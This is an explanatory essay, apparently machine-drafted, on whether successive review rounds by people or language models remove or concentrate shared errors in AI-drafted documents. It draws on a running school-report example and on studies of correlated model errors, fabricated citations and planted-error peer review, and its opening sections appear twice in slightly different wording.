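# Whether Repeated Review Corrects or Amplifies Shared Errors in AI-Drafted Documents

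## What counts as a shared error, and what a review round can do to it

In repeated review of an AI-drafted document, a large language model (an AI system that produces text) writes a draft, and people or other models then check it for mistakes in successive passes. Editors have long expected that a mistake one reader misses will probably be caught by the next. This works well for mistakes that readers miss by chance, but badly for those that every reader in the process is inclined to miss.

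Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University's School of Nursing, was using an AI app to polish a paper when it inserted a citation to a study that does not exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that the journal queried the reference a few weeks after Topaz submitted the paper. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese-language interview, adds that Topaz had deliberately checked all his citations, knowing that language models invent sources, and still missed the false one through several rounds of revision. All three accounts rely on Topaz's word, and only CBS mentions peer reviewers, but they agree that an expert on AI missed the reference and the journal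 noticed it.

Why would several layers of reviewers miss the same thing? The letter that Topaz's team later published in *The Lancet*, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes, points to a habit: about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, which the team takes as confirmation that checking references is not standard in peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that it would be unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference. Fair enough, but then a third reviewer who does not look references up gives no more protection against a false one than the first two did. (The letter's main subject is an audit of published papers, in which the rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026, by Columbia Nursing's summary.)

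### The terms, with a school report as the example

Suppose a town council asks a model to write a report on whether the town needs a second primary school. The *draft* is whichever version of the document the next reader receives, whether the model's first version or a later corrected one. A *review round* is one pass in which a reviewer reads the current draft and reports errors, whether or not anyone then revises it. For example, the planning officer might return the school report with eight marginal notes.

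In *parallel review*, reviewers work separately on the same draft, as when three officers each annotate Monday's version. In *sequential review*, they work one after another, so the second officer reads Monday's version with the first officer's corrections already in it. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has at least three reviewers evaluate each submission. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, nevertheless found at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 of the 4,841 accepted papers it examined from the 2025 conference. Its count covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many fabricated citations the reviewers stopped.

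Counting errors requires a unit to check and a standard to check it against. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that pass text down a chain, splits every text into minimal statements that a checker can verify one at a time. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors spreading among cooperating models, uses two standards. A claim is an error if it contradicts the facts, as a wrong closing date for the town's old school would. It is also an error if it lacks support in the material the writer had, as when a sentence credits the council's parent survey with a finding that is not in the survey. That sentence is an error even if the finding happens to be true.

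A *shared error* is an error in the draft that the reviewers are also disposed to make or to overlook. Suppose the draft gives the town's population growth since the last census as 12 per cent, the true figure is 2 per cent, and the reviewing model learned the same bad estimate in training. That model would also have written 12 per cent if it had been the drafter. Topaz's peer reviewers would presumably never have invented his reference, but none of them spotted that it was false. Whether an error is shared therefore depends on who the reviewers are. If someone who looks up every reference joins them, the false citation is no longer shared by the whole set.

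A *false premise* is a false claim that other statements in the document rely on. The 12 per cent figure is one, because the pupil forecast, the number of classrooms and the cost estimate all follow from it. A misspelt street name is not, because nothing else depends on it. Topaz worries about the same dependence between documents. Clinical guidelines cite reviews, and reviews cite studies, so if a study is fictional, he told Bove, "the whole structure inherits it".

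An *escaped error* is an error still in the document at release, such as an incorrect figure of 12 per cent that the council prints and posts to every household. A *false positive* is a reported error that is not an error, such as when an officer strikes out the correct opening date of the existing school.

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's reports that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds. If the school report contains ten errors and six of the planning officer's eight notes each identify a different one, the officer's precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 67 per cent here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so an officer who marked every sentence as wrong would find all ten errors but still get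 a poor F1 because precision would be low.

### Removed, unchanged or entrenched

Writers on this subject often say that review "amplifies" errors, but the word can mean different things. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with teams of models on six sets of tasks and defines two "error amplification" factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single model's, and it is about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor estimates, from execution logs, how much extra computation the team's coordination failures cause, and it ranges from about 4 to 17. One could therefore cite the same study for a seventeenfold amplification of errors or for a failure rate 10 to 30 per cent higher. Neither factor measures what happens to a particular false statement.

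A person running a review needs to follow each particular statement, and a round can do one of three things to a false one. It can remove the statement, as when the officer looks up the census and corrects 12 per cent to 2. It can leave the statement unchanged, with the same amount of text relying on it. Or it can *entrench* the statement, making it harder to remove because more text, agreement or confidence now rests on it. A reviewer who asks for a section on staffing, and gets one calculated from the 12 per cent, has entrenched the figure without commenting on it.

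Removed errors are easy to tell from surviving ones if someone has a list of the draft's errors, which in practice means that an experimenter planted them or checked every claim beforehand. The experimenter can then count the errors left after each round. An average score is a poor substitute for that count, because a model can lower it by adding true sentences around a false one that it leaves unchanged. Jamshidi and colleagues use a hallucination score averaged over all the claims in a text, and divide the score of the last text in a chain by the score of the first. A ratio below 1 means attenuation, near 1 preservation, and above 1 amplification. In their chains of three models, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of 0.644, which counts as attenuation, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

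Entrenchment takes more counting, because the false sentence itself may not change by a letter.

- Statements that depend on the premise. Xie and colleagues supply a usable test: a text has adopted a false claim if it entails the claim, or if its conclusion would fail with the claim removed or negated. Applied to the school report sentence by sentence, the test might find three dependent statements in Monday's draft and nine in Thursday's.
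- Stated confidence. "Growth may have reached 12 per cent, on one estimate" can turn into "given growth of 12 per cent" without anyone having looked at new evidence.
- Resistance to correction. Hand the reviser the census table after the first round, and in a separate run after the third, and record how often the figure gets corrected each time, and whether the forecast and the budget get corrected with it.

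The last of these comes closest to the definition, and I expect it to take the most work to measure, because it requires running the same process several times.

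## What counts as a shared error, and what a review round can do to it

In repeated review of an AI-drafted document, a large language model (an AI system that produces text) writes a draft, and people or other models then check it for mistakes over several rounds. This relies on the old editorial expectation that if one reader misses a mistake, the next will probably catch it. Repeated review works well for mistakes that readers overlook by chance, but badly for those that every reader is inclined to overlook.

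Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University's School of Nursing, had such a mistake in his own work when an AI app he was using to polish a paper added a citation to a study that does not exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the citation passed through several layers of peer review before one editor caught it. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that the journal queried the reference a few weeks after Topaz submitted the paper. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language interview, adds that Topaz had deliberately checked all his citations because he knew that language models invent sources, and that the false one remained through several rounds of his own revision. All three accounts rely on Topaz's word, and only CBS mentions peer reviewers, but in each of them Topaz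 missed the false reference and the journal caught it.

Why would several layers of reviewers miss the same thing? The letter that Topaz's team later published in *The Lancet*, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes, points to a habit. About one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, which the team takes as confirmation that checking references is not standard in peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that it would be unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference. Fair enough, but then a third reviewer who does not look references up gives little more protection against a false one than the first two did. (The letter's main subject is an audit of published papers, in which the rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026, by Columbia Nursing's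 summary.)

### The terms, with a school report as the example

Suppose a town council asks a model to write a report on whether the town needs a second primary school. The *draft* is the document as the next reader receives it, whether that is the model's first version or a corrected one. A *review round* is one pass in which a reviewer reads the current draft and reports errors, as when the planning officer returns the report with notes in the margin. A revision may or may not follow.

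In *parallel review*, reviewers work separately on the same draft, as when three officers each annotate Monday's version. In *sequential review*, they work one after another, so the second officer reads Monday's version with the first officer's corrections already in it. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has at least three reviewers evaluate each submission. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, still found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of the 4,841 accepted papers it examined from the 2025 conference. The count covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many fabricated citations the reviewers stopped.

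Counting errors requires deciding how big one error is. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a study of models that pass text down a chain, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) split every text into minimal statements that a checker can verify one at a time. Counting also requires a standard for what counts as an error, and Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use two in *From Spark to Fire*, a study of errors spreading among cooperating models. A claim is an error if it contradicts the facts, such as a wrong closing date for the town's old school. It is also an error if the material the writer had doesn't support it, such as a sentence that credits the council's parent survey with a finding the survey doesn't contain, even if that finding is true.

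A *shared error* is an error in the draft that the reviewers are also prone to make or overlook. Suppose the draft gives the town's population growth since the last census as 12 per cent, when the true figure is 2 per cent. If the reviewing model picked up the same bad estimate in training, it would have written 12 per cent too. Topaz's peer reviewers would presumably never have invented his reference, but they all seem to have had a habit of taking references on trust. Whether an error is shared therefore depends on the particular set of reviewers, and the false citation stops being a shared error once someone who looks up every reference joins them.

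A *false premise* is a false claim that other statements in the document rely on. The 12 per cent is one, because the pupil forecast, the number of classrooms and the cost estimate all follow from it. A misspelt street name is an error but not a false premise, because nothing else depends on it. Topaz worries about the same dependence between documents. Clinical guidelines cite reviews, and reviews cite studies, so he told Bove that if a study at the bottom is fictional, "the whole structure inherits it".

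An *escaped error* is an error still in the document at release, such as an incorrect figure of 12 per cent that the council prints and posts to every household. A *false positive* is something correct that a reviewer reports as an error, as when an officer strikes out the correct opening date of the existing school.

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's reports that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds. If the school report contains ten errors and six of the planning officer's eight notes each identify a different one, the officer's precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67 per cent for the officer. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an officer who marked every sentence as wrong would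 find all ten errors but still get a poor F1.

### Removed, unchanged or entrenched

Writers on this subject often say that a process "amplifies" errors, but the word can mean different things. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with teams of models on six sets of tasks and defines two "error amplification" factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single model's, and it is about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor estimates, from execution logs, how much extra computation the team's coordination failures cause, and it ranges from about 4 to 17. One could therefore cite the same study for a seventeenfold amplification of errors or for a failure rate 10 to 30 per cent higher. Neither factor measures what happens to a particular false statement.

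A review round can remove a false statement, leave it unchanged, or entrench it. TheError is removed if the officer looks up the census and changes 12 per cent to 2. It is unchanged if the 12 per cent stays and the same amount of text depends on it. *Entrenchment* means that a false premise becomes harder to remove because more text depends on it, or because people agree with it more or are more confident in it. A reviewer who asks for a section on staffing, and gets one calculated from the 12 per cent, has helped to entrench the figure without commenting on it.

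Removed errors are easy to tell from surviving ones if someone has a list of the draft's errors and counts those left after each round. In practice, this means that an experimenter planted the errors or checked every claim beforehand. Averages are a poor substitute for that count. Jamshidi and colleagues divide the hallucination score of the last text in a chain by the score of the first. A ratio below 1 means attenuation, near 1 preservation, and above 1 amplification. In their chains of three models, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of 0.644, which counts as attenuation. Yet factual accuracy fell too, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score also averages over all the claims in a text, so a model can lower it by adding true sentences while leaving a false one unchanged.

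Entrenchment takes more counting, because the false sentence itself may not change by a letter.

- Statements that depend on the premise. Xie and colleagues supply a usable test: a text has adopted a false claim if it entails the claim, or if its conclusion would fail with the claim removed or negated. Applied to the school report sentence by sentence, the test might find three dependent statements in Monday's draft and nine in Thursday's.
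- Stated confidence. "Growth may have reached 12 per cent, on one estimate" can turn into "given growth of 12 per cent" without anyone having looked at new evidence.
- Resistance to correction. Hand the reviser the census table after the first round, and in a separate run after the third, and record how often the figure gets corrected each time, and whether the forecast and the budget change with it.

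Resistance to correction is the hardest of these to measure, and it is easy to measure something simpler instead. Xie and colleagues call it "consensus inertia", but they count the erroneous material the models produced before a correction arrived. That count measures how much needs fixing, not whether the models would refuse the correction.

The finished document can also mislead, because a report built on the 12 per cent still reaches the right recommendation if the town needs a second school for some other reason. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that quite different histories of adopting and correcting an error can end in the same final answer. They therefore run the same process twice on the same task, once with a planted error and once without, and compare the texts at every step as well as at the end.

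### What three reviewers leave behind

If a draft has 100 errors and three reviewers each miss 40 per cent of them, the expected number that all three miss is 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4, provided their misses are independent. Independence means that one reviewer missing an error does not make another more or less likely to miss it.

If ten of the 100 errors are instead invisible to all three reviewers, and each reviewer catches two thirds of the other 90, each still catches 60 errors, so testing the reviewers separately would show no difference. Together, the three reviewers miss 90 × (1/3)³, or about 3.3, of the visible errors, plus all ten invisible ones. About 13.3 errors survive, about twice as many as under independence, and three quarters of them are shared.

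| Rounds | Errors left, independent misses | Errors left, ten invisible to all | Shared errors as a percentage of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 75 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 90 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 96 |

Every row has ten shared errors, so the review rounds do not add any. The last column rises from 10 per cent to 96 because the rounds remove the other errors and leave the ones that these reviewers cannot see. Review therefore concentrates the shared errors without amplifying them. This does not require the reviewers to persuade each other or the text to grow, and it happens just as much when the three work in parallel without contact.

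The two cases look alike in the review reports. In the third round, the reviewer finds 9.6 errors under independence and 6.7 with the ten shared errors. The draft with the shared errors has twice as many errors left, but someone reading only the reports would probably think it was cleaner because the reviewer found fewer.

Errors need not be completely invisible to produce this effect. If each error has its own probability *m* of getting past any one reviewer, the expected number of survivors after *r* rounds is the sum of *m*^*r* over all the errors. For a given average *m*, that sum is smallest when every error is equally hard to see. With two reviewers, the average of *m*² equals the square of the average *m* plus the variance of *m*. In the example that is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which is why the table shows 20 survivors after the second round rather than the 16 expected if all errors were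 equally hard to see. So two reviewers who never confer will still miss the same errors more often than chance predicts, because some errors are harder to see than others.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, hoping that they won't make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed theoretically that engineers cannot simply assume this independence. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986, in what *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) calls the first large-scale experiment of its kind, and found that some errors in the separately written versions were not independent. A few types of fault accounted for most of the coincidences, and Bishop later traced many common faults to gaps and ambiguities in the shared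 specification. Reviewers who all work from the same vague instructions are in a similar position. Hatton's later analysis found that several versions can still be worth having even though their faults are not independent, which is consistent with the table, where 13.3 errors is still far better than 40.

The arithmetic holds only if every reported error is repaired correctly, repairs introduce no new errors, and an error is as easy to see in the third round as in the first. The last condition fails when an error becomes entrenched. Suppose a false premise has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each reviewer. It then survives three rounds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the text accumulating around it raises the chance of a miss to 70 per cent in the second round and 90 per cent in the third, it survives with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5 per cent. These rates are invented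 for illustration, but such an effect would properly count as amplification, because the earlier rounds would have made the later ones worse at removing the error.

If the reviewers' misses stay as they are in the table, no number of additional rounds can bring the count below ten errors. Three reviewers who still catch 60 errors each but share only five blind spots leave about 9.8.

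## Choosing reviewers who miss different errors

Reviewers can miss the same errors, so the natural remedy is to choose reviewers who have less in common. A council that used one company's model to write its school report might have another company's model review the draft, hoping that the two have different blind spots. Researchers have tested this with exam questions, by comparing the wrong answers that different models give, and with documents, by planting errors and recording which reviewers find them. The exam results suggest that adding a second model is barely worth the trouble, but the planted-error results suggest that it is well worth it.

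### Comparing wrong answers

Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) look only at the questions both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average pair among 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have agreed a third of the time. On 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most of them with ten options, the average pair among 349 models agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, against 12.7 per cent for random choices. One Helm pair, with one model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave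 the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

Sharing a developer is associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only for the Hugging Face models, is associated with another 7.6 points. Accuracy matters too, and on Helm it matters much more than the developer. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement on Helm and 5 points more on the Hugging Face questions. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, sharing a developer made no clear difference, but the more accurate models again had more similar errors. Replacing one company's best model with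 another's may therefore remove a small source of agreement, the shared developer, but leave a large one, the models' high accuracy.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same wrong answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

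Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the question or its answer key is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a hard general-knowledge exam and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those cases the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But every pair had at least 994 joint errors, so a few bad questions cannot explain the general pattern.

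A more serious limitation is that agreement when both are wrong ignores how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, but only five of those are the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer to four of the five. Their agreement is 80 per cent, which sounds terrible, yet the reviewer would repeat only four of the drafter's 20 errors. Now suppose another two models fail on exactly the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answer to eight. Their agreement is only 40 per cent, but the reviewer would repeat eight of the drafter's 20 errors. (On the other 12 it would at least disagree with the draft, which might make someone look the answer up.)

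Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure that gets these two cases the right way round. They run each model five times on every question and compare each of one model's five answers with each of the other's, which makes 25 pairings. Their correlated wrong-answer measure is

CWA = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings in which at least one answer is wrong,

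with both counts summed over all the questions. For example, suppose that one model answers a question with the wrong option B four times and correctly once, while another answers B twice, the wrong option D once and correctly twice. They give the same wrong answer in 4 × 2 = 8 pairings, and both are right in 1 × 2 = 2, so CWA for that question is 8/23, or 35 per cent. Running each model only once could have shown anything from complete agreement to none. For the two invented pairs in the previous paragraph, with one run each, CWA is 4/35, or 11 per cent, and 8/20, or 40 per cent.

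Some agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because certain wrong options attract everyone. If the two models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, Tieman and Markou take the expected value as

CWA_exp = *h* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂),

where *h* is how often wrong answers from the other models match each other. The corrected score is κ = (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp), so 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum. Across 38 models, which form 703 pairs, and ten benchmarks, the average κ was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike. Even the most different pairs therefore failed together more than expected, though nowhere near completely. Tieman and Markou note that CWA still mixes failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer.

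### How many independent reviewers three models are worth

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measures shared error in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference (0.78). For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

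A correlation like this translates into an effective number of reviewers. Suppose *k* reviewers each estimate the number of pupils the town will have in ten years. If their errors all have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent reviewers would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

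*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation *r* | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of reviewers at 0.77 can be worth more than 1.3. (Spiro gives "approximately 1.3" for the three models, which is really this upper limit.)

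The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that someone averages their numbers. It also leaves out any average bias they have in common. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging can't remove that bias.

Both correlations in Spiro's comparison also need careful interpretation, because any two forecasters' errors are calculated from the same outcome, and this alone raises *r*. If two people independently drew forecasts uniformly at random between 0 and 1, for questions of which half turn out "yes", the outcome would have a variance of 1/4 and each forecast would add 1/12, so their errors would have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The right baseline for Spiro's models is certainly not zero, but it is not 0.75 either, because they did much better than random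 guessing. The comparison needs individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

Spiro attributes the range for people to a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* summarises that paper as advice to average only the judges with the best records. An earlier manuscript by the same three researchers, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), gives no correlation between judges' errors, but it reports how much averaging helped, which depends on the correlation. The average of everyone's estimates had an error 37 per cent smaller than the typical judge's in laboratory tasks, and 21 per cent smaller in forecasts by professional economists. With panels of 30 to 35 people, correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 should have produced reductions of roughly 43 to 64 per cent, if the judges were about equally accurate and their errors roughly normal. On the same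 assumptions, the actual reductions suggest correlations nearer 0.4 for the laboratory tasks and 0.6 for the economists. Three economists whose errors were correlated at 0.6 would be worth about 1.4 independent ones, not much better than Spiro's three models.

### Finding planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from faulty statistics to unjustified generalisation. General-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed the papers, as did two paid reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked the matches.

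The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two paid tools brought the total to 93. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeats found no additional errors, though Litvak did not vary the settings that make a model's output more random. Similarly, when Bradley asked GPT-4o nine exam questions 1,200 times each, without the passage that contained the answer, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time on three of them.

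All seven errors that every system missed were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. One paper lost its statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and every exclusion. Without them, a careful reader would wonder whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. The equivalent in the school report would be leaving out the 60 empty places in the existing school. Every sentence in the draft could be true, and it could still lead the council to build a school it doesn't need.

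Models have trouble finding omissions even when they can see the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 per cent, and no model scored above 40 per cent on changes to computer code. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into poems instead, the three models they tested had an F1 of nearly 99.5 per cent. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, so a single missing caveat may be especially hard to find.

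These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well be better at comparing two texts. But Litvak's reviewers were 2026 models, and their task was harder because they saw only the edited paper. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because the attention mechanism has nothing there to attend to. Consistent with this, marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7 per cent on average. A checklist of what the school report must contain, with "spare places in existing schools" as one item, could help a reviewer in a similar way, although neither study tested checklists.

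For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and compared six models on 24 of the papers. They used OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model check a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. GPT-5.5 again found the most errors, 71.6 per cent, and the six models together found 83.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 found 83.3 per cent of the false claims and 85.2 per cent of the flawed experiments, but only 47.3 per cent of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

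Neither study measured precision. A comment that matches no planted error might be a false positive, or it might identify a flaw already in the paper. The number of comments still gives some idea of how much work pooling creates. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, while all the systems in Litvak's results made 3,641, including duplicates. The council would have to sort through over 3,000 more comments to find 22 more planted errors, or about 140 comments per error. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on the web, users liked more comments than they disliked (407 to 283), but only 2.5 per cent of the comments received any vote. False positives were the most common problem among the disliked comments, at 38.5 per cent.

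### Repeating a falsehood and overlooking a flaw

The planted-error results don't support Litvak's description of the models as "surprisingly uncorrelated" in the errors they catch, a description that also seems to contradict the exam results. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models individually missed 28.4, 31.9, 44.2, 47.4, 54.6 and 67.0 per cent of the errors. If their misses had been independent, only 0.7 per cent of the errors would have been missed by all six (the product of the six rates). In fact, 16.7 per cent were missed by all six, about 24 times as many.

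Litvak doesn't report which systems missed the same errors, but a similar calculation is possible. The best systems from each of the five suppliers caught 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, all five would have missed about two of the same errors, but they missed at least seven.

The six models tested by Nguyen and colleagues together left about as many errors as 1.4 independent copies of the best reviewer, GPT-5.5, would have, since 0.284 to the power 1.4 is about 0.17. For all of Litvak's systems, the equivalent is about 2.1 copies of the best one. This measure differs from *n* in the formula above, but it leads to much the same conclusion, that a pool of models catches about as many errors as far fewer independent ones would.

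Pooling looks much better in these studies than in Spiro's mostly because of how the process combines the reviewers. Averaging dilutes the one good forecast with two bad ones, but in a search for errors a single report is enough if whoever revises the draft acts on it. Even 1.4 reviewers in place of one reduced the missed errors from 28.4 to 16.7 per cent. The effective-number formula suits a panel that grades a draft better than one that looks for mistakes in it.

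The two kinds of test also measure different failures. A model that answers an exam question wrongly often has a false belief, or at least a strong leaning towards one option. A model that misses a planted error may be able to give the correct fact when asked, but have overlooked the error or not judged it worth a comment. Two models can share many false beliefs and still differ in which passages they read closely.

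An AI-drafted report can contain both slips and false beliefs, but the planted errors more closely resemble slips. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one model wrote the errors and another discarded edits that it did not classify as real errors, so a falsehood that both models treated as true would have had little chance of getting into the test. They acknowledge that their errors may lean towards mistakes that language models detect easily, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Litvak made the errors harder and added deletions because the models found the first set too easily. The totals of 71 and 93 therefore depend partly on the point at which Litvak stopped making these changes.

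A planted error can also be easier to catch because the rest of the document was written from the correct fact. If an experimenter changes 2 per cent to 12 per cent in a finished report, the pupil forecast a page later still assumes 2 per cent, and a reviewer can catch the contradiction without knowing anything about the town. When the drafting model makes the error itself, it bases the forecast, the classrooms and the budget on 12 per cent, so a reviewer needs to know the right figure or look it up. The exam results are therefore a better guide than the planted errors to whether a second model will catch such a false premise from memory, and they are less encouraging.

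### What a different reviewer buys

| Change | Planted errors found before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model three times (Litvak) | varies by model | no additional errors |
| Have GPT-5.5 read passage by passage instead of in one go (Nguyen and colleagues) | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Add five other models to GPT-5.5 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Add all the other general-purpose models to GPT-5.5 (Litvak) | 71% | 91% |
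| Add two paid reviewing tools to the general-purpose models (Litvak) | 91% | 93% |

Running the same reviewer again, the easiest option, gave no benefit in Litvak's test. This differs from having the drafting model review the document in a fresh session, which changes what the reviewer has seen. Since three runs of one reviewer also produce more comments, the result suggests that pooling different reviewers doesn't work merely by adding comments. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments, more than any other system, but caught five fewer errors than it did with extra reasoning, when it made 512.

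Getting GPT-5.5 to read differently improved the review as much as adding five other models did afterwards. So it makes sense to check that the first model is reading the whole document closely before paying for a second.

A second model helps with slips, but whether it comes from a different developer is only a rough guide to which one to choose. A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. A weaker model can therefore be the better choice, just as a panel of less expert but more independent judges can beat a panel of experts who make the same errors. Mannes and colleagues trace this result to Hogarth's work in 1978. The council could compare reviewers by planting a few errors in old reports and checking which ones each reviewer catches.

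Tieman and Markou's method compares models without an answer key. They collected up to 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately, with a correction for how often each character occurs. Pairs whose responses shared less structure also made fewer of the same mistakes on the ten exams, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.22), and nobody has yet shown that choosing reviewers this way catches more errors.

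Using a different kind of reviewer changes what gets commented on more than using a different model does. For 70 conference papers, Nguyen and colleagues compared the paragraphs that human reviewers criticised with those that three AI reviewing systems criticised. On average, both groups criticised 7.2 paragraphs per paper, while only the humans criticised another 9.0 and only the AI systems another 14.7. Humans wrote 39 per cent of all comments but 80 per cent of those about a paper as a whole, such as whether it was new. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on claims, experiments and mathematics. Nobody knew the full set of errors in these papers, so the comparison can't show how many errors each group missed.

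Human reviewers may share a model's errors too. Spiro found that, on questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters and the three models tended to overestimate the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five topics and just misses statistical significance, but a shared tendency is plausible because the models learned from what people wrote. A planning officer who has read the same newspaper articles about the town's rapid growth as the model that wrote the draft may well accept the 12 per cent figure too.

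## Deciding what reviewers see and how many rounds to run

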